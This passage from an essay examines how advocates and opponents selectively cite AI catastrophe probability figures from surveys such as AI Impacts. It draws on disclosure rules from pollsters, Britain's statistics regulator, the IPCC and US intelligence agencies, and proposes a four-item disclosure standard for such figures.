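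Jake Gold, a software engineer, wants people at AI companies to stop publishing their estimates of the probability of catastrophe. He argues that a probability implies evidence as well as expertise. During the COVID-19 pandemic, epidemiologists could study earlier outbreaks and well-tested biological mechanisms, while an estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI comes mostly from judgement. He thinks people should explain how things could go wrong without attaching a number.

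Gold is right that a bare "10%" can look like a measurement. Calling the number a personal judgement would remove most of the false precision and still tell readers how worried Hubinger is. If he had written only that AI "could kill all humans", readers would not know whether he meant one chance in ten or one in a million, which call for very different policies.

### Whether the citer would keep the same statistic

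A choice of figure is defensible if the figure answers the question under discussion and the person citing it would use the same statistic if it supported the other side. The second condition matters because people can nearly always find a respectable reason for a choice after seeing the numbers.

An advocate who uses the mean because it suits cost-benefit decisions should also accept it when it is less alarming. If the advocate cited the AI Impacts mean in 2022 but switched to the median in 2023, when only the mean had fallen, they probably had a different reason for citing the mean or had stopped applying this one. An opponent who prefers the median because it describes typical opinion can't use the fall in the mean to argue that typical researchers have become less worried.

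Anyone who uses the survey to argue for a halt to AI should also count the good outcomes that a halt might prevent or delay, and use the same statistic for both good and bad outcomes. This comparison doesn't settle whether a halt is worthwhile, because extinction might be far worse than the best outcome is good.

Opponents who use the geometric mean of the odds to lower the estimated risk of extinction should also use it when it makes powerful AI look more certain. If one expert gives a 90% chance that AI will surpass people at every task by some date and another gives 99.9%, the ordinary mean is about 95%, but the geometric method gives 99%.

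Outsiders can't know which statistic a writer would have cited if the results had been different, but they can often compare which statistics the same writer cited from two sets of results. A writer who switches from one statistic to another may have a good reason, such as a new question or new information. If so, the writer should be able to give a reason that would have applied even if the numbers had been reversed.

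Two people can meet both conditions and still cite different figures from the same survey. An opponent may correctly say that the typical researcher puts the risk at 5%, and an advocate may correctly use the 16.2% mean to argue that a precaution is worth its cost. They may disagree only about whether a law should follow typical expert opinion or guard against the chance that the most worried experts are right.

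## Disclosure rules that could limit selective citation

Two people can cite different figures from the same survey in good faith, but a reader who sees only one figure can't tell whether the choice was fair. Pollsters, climate scientists and intelligence analysts have all written rules about what must accompany a number or a forecast. Most of these rules bind the people who produce a figure, which limits how much they could reduce selective citation by others. In 2022, for example, AI Impacts listed the 5% median beside the 10% one, and advocates of regulation who cited the survey still left out the 5%.

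### Rules for opinion polls

Members of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) promise to follow its *Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), which requires them to release twelve kinds of information with their results. These include the sponsor, the exact wording of the questions, how the researchers recruited respondents, the dates, the number of completed interviews and the study's limitations.

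The response rate is not among the items that members must disclose immediately. They must supply the records needed to calculate it only if someone requests them, and they have 30 days to do so. A press release about AI Impacts' 2023 survey could therefore probably meet the immediate requirements without mentioning that 85% of the researchers invited did not respond.

Other parts of the code would help more. Members must correct "factual misrepresentations or distortions" of their data, in a forum as similar as possible to the one where the mistake appeared. AI Impacts includes the New York Times essay in its list of notable citations without pointing out the essay's errors. That would fall short of the standard, though the code binds only members. The code also reserves the words "poll" and "survey" for data that come mainly from people, so the median of 10% that Kauk obtained from 241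 language models would not count as a survey result.

Anyone can file a complaint under AAPOR's procedures, even against a non-member. Members can lose their membership, but non-members face at most public criticism. Research Live's *AAPOR calls out Strategic Vision over poll disclosure* describes one such case, in which the association found a polling firm in violation for withholding its response rates and its weighting or estimating procedures. The chair of the standards committee stressed that the investigation did not assess the polls' accuracy. AAPOR also ruled against the researcher Gilbert Burnham over a survey he published in the Lancet, so academic work is not exempt.

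The British Polling Council's *Overview Of The Rules Of Disclosure* gives member companies two working days to publish full tables and the exact questions, or to provide them on request. When a client publicises part of a private poll, the polling company must also release any other findings that "cast doubt on those that have been published".

If a campaign group commissioned ten questions about AI and publicised only the most alarming answer, the polling company would have to publish any result that undermined that answer, but the group could still leave that result out of its leaflets. A company that refuses to disclose can face probation, suspension or expulsion under the British Polling Council's *Objects And Rules*, but there is no penalty for the client or for a newspaper that repeats the claim.

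### Britain's rules for people who quote figures

Britain also has standards for public bodies that use other people's numbers. According to the Office for Statistics Regulation's *The Code of Practice for Statistics*, these standards apply to ministers and their special advisers as well as statisticians, and cover speeches, interviews and social media posts. Under the regulator's *Standards for the Public Use of Statistics, Data and Wider Analysis*, they should not cherry-pick figures, take them out of context or place undue certainty on them. They should also cite their sources, even on social media.

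The Office for Statistics Regulation's test for a misleading statement is close to the definition of selective citation used here. Under its *Our Interventions Policy*, an accurate statement can be misleading if it conveys something "the wider relevant statistical evidence would not support". Neither the test nor the definition depends on motive, which the regulator acknowledges can be hard to establish.

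These standards would apply to a minister who told a radio programme that half of AI researchers see a 10% chance of extinction. The regulator's legal remit covers only official statistics, so it could only give advice about a survey of AI researchers. It expects members of parliament outside the government to meet the same standards as ministers, but generally leaves the media to other regulators.

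A recent case closely resembles the misuse of AI risk figures. The official inquiry into Britain's handling of COVID-19 wrote in a summary that modelling had "established" that an earlier mandatory lockdown would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England. In a letter of February 2026, the Office for Statistics Regulation objected that this overstated the certainty of the modelling. The regulator had also found that the scenario behind the number moved voluntary measures a week earlier too, so the summary misstated the conditions for the estimate.

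The main report explained some of the uncertainty, but the summary did not. In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, Connah accepted on the inquiry's behalf that "established" was too definitive. The inquiry introduced stronger checks on its summaries and posted both letters online beside the report. This came more than two months after the complaint, when the media had already covered the 23,000 figure widely.

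### Standard words for likelihood

Climate scientists and intelligence analysts often express probabilities in words. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out a common vocabulary for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments. Authors use one scale for how likely an outcome is and another for their confidence in a finding, based on the evidence and the agreement among scientists. Climate-ADAPT describes the guidance as "intended to assist" authors. The IPCC (2018) has a protocol for dealing with errors in its reports, but an author who uses a term loosely faces no penalty.

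American intelligence agencies must follow *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. It assigns a probability range to each term for likelihood, from "almost no chance" (1–5%) to "almost certain" (95–99%). Analysts must not state a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. They must acknowledge significant information that counts against their judgement and explain any change in their judgement. The agencies review samples of their own work, and an ombuds handles analysts' complaints about bias or political pressure.

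Stating likelihood separately from confidence would suit AI forecasts well. Geoffrey Hinton's estimate could be reported as "The chance is 10–20%. Confidence in this estimate is very low, because nobody has a sound method for making it." This wording would make it harder for opponents of regulation to present the uncertainty as a low probability, or for advocates to present the probability as a measurement.

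The standard terms would be much less useful. On the intelligence scale, Hinton's 10–20% is "very unlikely" and the 3% from AI experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament is "almost no chance". The AI Impacts median of 5% is on the border between those two terms, and the superforecasters' 0.38% is below the bottom of the scale. The IPCC uses some of the same words for different ranges, with "very unlikely" meaning at most 10%. An opponent could cite the intelligence scale to call a 15% risk of extinction "very unlikely", although few readers would expect the phrase to describe a risk that high.

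Rules for expert elicitation, the formal collection of specialists' judgements, are closer to what AI surveys need. The European Food Safety Authority (2014), in *Guidance on Expert Knowledge Elicitation in Food and Feed Safety Risk Assessment*, asks people who run elicitations to document the question, how they chose the experts and how they combined the answers. The guidance is for the agency's own risk assessments and doesn't bind anyone who later quotes the results.

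### Do such rules work?

Nobody appears to have tested a disclosure rule on AI catastrophe figures, but evidence from other fields suggests that people often neglect rules that nobody enforces. US law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to report their results within a year of finishing. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked 4,209 trials that were due to report. Only 41% had met the deadline, and 36% had not reported at all. The government could have fined sponsors who didn't comply, but it had not done so.

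That result is discouraging for a voluntary rule about p(doom), though reporting a whole trial takes far more work than adding a sentence to an article. Drug companies may also have commercial reasons to keep results private, whereas the survey figures that advocates and opponents omit are usually already public.

Climate scientists have had trouble applying their guidance consistently. Janzwood notes in *Confident, likely, or both* that critics found the guidance was applied inconsistently in the IPCC's fifth assessment report, and that the differences between the guidance's scales remain unclear. In *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022) surveyed IPCC authors from different disciplines about how they interpret confidence and likelihood terms. Physical scientists knew the guidance better than the other experts and followed it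 more often.

Intelligence agencies have had similar problems with confidence levels. According to a 2019 paper from the National Intelligence University (2024), later approved for release by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, officials revised the guidance repeatedly without ending the confusion, and analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default. Senior readers had asked what it meant when a likelihood and a confidence level appeared in one sentence. The 2015 directive separated the two, but according to the paper this didn't end the confusion either. The paper reviews past practice and includes no experiment, so it can't show whether readers would have done worse without the rules.

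Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, asked members of the public to interpret sentences from IPCC reports. Readers tended to interpret probability terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, so they overestimated the likelihood of "very unlikely" events. Printing the numerical range beside each term brought their answers closer to the official meaning. A disclosure for AI figures should therefore use numbers, with words only as an addition.

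Writers may worry that admitting uncertainty will reduce readers' trust. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports five experiments on this with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words instead of as a numerical range. However, the experiments covered subjects such as unemployment and migration, where the ranges are narrow. A range of 0% to 70% for a catastrophe might reduce trust much more, perhaps justifiably.

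Corrections can also change what people believe. In *The global effectiveness of fact-checking*, Porter and Wood (2021) report experiments in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom. Fact-checks reduced belief in false claims by at least 0.59 points on a five-point scale, and most of the effects were still detectable more than two weeks later. The main limitation is that the researchers showed participants the corrections, while outside an experiment many people who see the original claim never see the correction.

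Britain's Office for Statistics Regulation issued 111 private responses and 19 public ones, according to its *Annual review of casework 2025/26* (2026), so about 85% of its replies could not reach the public directly. Its *Annual Report 2025/26* (2026) puts the median time to close a case at 22 days. Private letters may still prevent the body that receives them from repeating a mistake.

The Office for Statistics Regulation's *2025/26 casework themes* describes how several political parties responded to its interventions. The Conservative Party posted a chart on X in which the number of new homes appeared to halve between two years, when it had fallen by about 6%. The party did not change the post, which had more than 3.3 million views, after the regulator contacted it. The Welsh Labour party deleted a post claiming 100,000 apprenticeships when the latest published count was 77,385. The Scottish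 National Party corrected a figure in its manifesto. Since the regulator chose these examples for its own report, they don't show how often its interventions succeed.

The annual numbers can't show whether misuse is becoming more common either. The use or misuse of statistics accounted for 32% of the regulator's cases in 2024/25 and 40% in 2025/26. But the total number of cases fell from 219 to 167, so the number in this category fell slightly, from roughly 70 to 67. People could cite the same figures as evidence of either an increase or a decrease.

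### A short disclosure for AI catastrophe figures

A rule for AI figures should be short enough for people to follow in a speech or an article. Four items would prevent most of the misleading citations described in earlier sections:

1. The exact outcome, the time span and any condition attached to the question.
2. Who answered, how many people that was, what share of those invited took part, and the year.
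3. The median and some measure of how widely the answers varied.
4. The comparable figure from the same source that least helps the writer's argument.

Polling rules already require most of the first two items. The third matters because answers about AI vary much more than the margins of error pollsters report. A writer who needs the mean for a cost-benefit argument can still use it, as long as they also give the median.

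The fourth item extends the British Polling Council's rule about findings that cast doubt on published ones, and applies it to the person making the claim. It needs a definition of "comparable", or people will choose the contrary figure that least weakens their case. A workable definition would cover figures for the same outcome and time span, using the same statistic, from a different group or a different version of the question.

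Under this definition, the two sides would often have to print the same pair of numbers. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, an advocate who cites the 10% median for loss of control and an opponent who cites the 5% median for any AI cause would each have to give both figures. Anyone who cites the tournament superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction by 2100 would also have to give the AI experts' 3%. Readers would see both numbers, even if the writers disagreed about which deserves more weight.

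### Two claims rewritten

In *Time* in 2023, Max Tegmark wrote that half of AI researchers put the chance of AI driving humanity extinct at 10% or more. Someone who wanted to make the same point today could use the larger and more recent survey:

> In a 2023 survey, 661 AI researchers gave a median 10% chance that people's inability to control advanced AI would at some point cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and 51% of them gave at least 10%. Another 1,321 respondents, asked about the chance of the same outcome from any AI cause, gave a median of 5%, with the middle 90% of answers ranging from 0% to 70%. About 15% of the researchers invited took part in the survey.

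The new version is longer and less dramatic, but it keeps the finding that made Tegmark's claim worth citing. Half of the people who answered this question saw at least a one in ten chance of disaster. Tegmark could still add the asteroid comparison, and readers could better judge whether it was fair.

Andrew Ng's statement to the US Senate in 2023 is harder to rewrite, because the source of the figure is one person's calculation. It contains no second group or alternative question to supply a contrary figure. In such cases the writer should use the best-known survey on the subject and say how its question differs:

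> Multiplying Andrew Ng's estimates for three steps gives a 1 in 10 million chance that a rogue AI system will wipe out humanity within 100 years, or 1 in 10,000 if each step is ten times as likely. These figures exclude other dangers, such as bioweapons. In a 2022 survey with a 17% response rate, 149 AI researchers gave a median 5% chance that AI would at some point cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment.

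The second range in the first sentence replaces a spread, since a single calculation has no distribution of answers. Ng could still argue that the researchers exaggerated the danger, but senators would know which estimate he was disputing.

To test whether the rewritten claims help, researchers could show some people the original sentence and others the rewritten one, then ask what a typical AI researcher thinks and how much AI researchers disagree. They should repeat the questions a few weeks later, because readers might remember the 10% and forget everything after it.

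### Who should do what

The disclosure would work better if several people shared the job, since each of them can fix a different mistake.

| Who | Main duty | What could enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Survey authors | Name the main question in advance and supply a short summary for others to quote | Professional codes, for those who join |
| Journalists | Put the outcome, the sample and the contrary figure in the article itself | Editors and, in some countries, press regulators |
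| Campaigners | Give all four items, and correct old pages and talks | A code that the group adopts voluntarily |
| Witnesses | Attach a source sheet for every probability in their testimony | Committee rules |
| Legislative staff | Check those sheets and the figures in draft bills | Committee chairs and members of the other party |

Survey authors already do much of what disclosure rules would require of them. AI Impacts asks about several topics in more than one way, keeps every version from one survey to the next, and points out the differences when it reports results. In 2023, it also looked up demographic details for many nonrespondents to check how representative the sample was. The team has published anonymised answers, which allowed critics such as Nirit Weiss-Blatt to examine them.

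AI Impacts could add a paragraph designed for quotation. Its 2022 results page was accurate, but anyone who wanted a one-sentence summary had to write their own, and several people did so badly. It could also keep a list of common misquotations beside the results, where journalists would find it when they looked up the survey. This would take less effort than chasing individual corrections.

Journalists have the most control over what the public reads. ESOMAR, an international association for market and opinion research, writes its guidance for those who publish polls as well as for researchers. It asks that any published report include the sponsor, population, sample size, method and dates. When space is limited, it allows some details to appear elsewhere. This is reasonable for a weighting method but not for a contrary figure, because hardly anyone will follow a link to check whether the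 article was fair.

Campaign groups could adopt a code without waiting for a law. The Office for Statistics Regulation encourages organisations outside government to apply its code voluntarily, and the Greater London Authority has done so. When the regulator asked about figures on American tourists that the authority had given a newspaper, the authority published its analysis. If a campaign group promised to follow such a code, critics could check its claims against specific rules. Such a promise would have given the Center for Humane Technology a reason to correct the "half of AI researchers" claim on its podcast page.

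Congressional witnesses are perhaps the easiest group to cover with disclosure rules. House committees already ask witnesses from outside the government to disclose relevant federal grants and payments from foreign governments. A committee could add a page where witnesses list the source of each probability they cite and the estimate that least supports their position. Staff could then prepare questions before the hearing. They could apply the same check to a bill's findings, so that findings citing Hinton's 10–20% would also have to include his time frame, if he gave one, and a lower estimate.

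### Objections

People often skip caveats, and the COVID-19 inquiry shows that a careful main report can't make up for a careless summary. These are good reasons to keep the disclosure short and put the contrary figure in the same passage as the claim. If a writer has room for only one of the four items, it should usually be the fourth. "Half saw at least a 10% chance, but the median on a broader question was 5%" leaves out a lot, but readers would learn that another figure was available.

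Writers could also exploit the definition of "comparable". Someone who wanted a high number could choose the tournament's question about catastrophe instead of the one about extinction, and report both groups' answers. The disclosure would be complete, but readers wouldn't know that the estimates for extinction were much lower. Survey researchers can make this harder by saying in advance which outcome they consider most important.

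British pollsters received similar advice after the 2015 general election polls proved inaccurate. An inquiry recommended that companies register voting-intention polls before starting fieldwork, according to the University of Southampton's *General Election Opinion Poll Inquiry publishes report* (2016). Registration can't stop someone from quoting a secondary result, but it lets readers see that the result was secondary. The inquiry also wanted pollsters to publish significance tests for changes between polls. Similar tests would help anyone comparing AI Impacts' 2022 and 2023 results.

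The fourth item could force a writer to repeat a bad number. Writers should be free to leave out figures that are almost certainly wrong, such as the 71% in an appendix to the AI Impacts preprint, provided they say why. Writers could abuse that exception too, but critics can check the reasons they give.

A law requiring everyone to print contrary figures would be a mistake and, in the United States, probably unconstitutional. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from political candidates they had criticised. Governments can require some factual disclosures in advertising, but an essay about AI is not an advertisement, and people can reasonably disagree about which figure is comparable. This objection does not apply to a committee that sets conditions for written testimony, or to a group that makes a promise about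 its own publications.

Social media is where the rules would help least. Jacob Coxon's resignation post had over 150 million views within about two days, while the British regulator's median case takes 22 days. Nobody could have reviewed the replies in time, and most of the people who wrote them belonged to no body with a code. The limited space is a weaker excuse than it seems, though. The following version of the advocate's claim takes about 200 characters, and X allows 280 even for free accounts:

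> In a 2023 survey with a 15% response rate, 661 AI researchers gave a median 10% chance that losing control of AI will cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment. Another 1,321 researchers, who were asked about the chance of such an outcome from AI for any reason, gave a median of 5%.

It omits the spread and the lack of a deadline, but it is still more informative than most newspaper accounts of the survey.

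A rule that applies only to numbers would give people a reason to avoid them. A senator who had to add a lower estimate to "10 to 20 percent" could write "a real chance" instead, as Bernie Sanders did in the *Wall Street Journal*, and an opponent could call the danger "speculative" without saying how unlikely they thought it was. The rule should therefore also require anyone who describes the likelihood of extinction in words, such as "likely" or "negligible", to give a rough probability range or say they don't have one.
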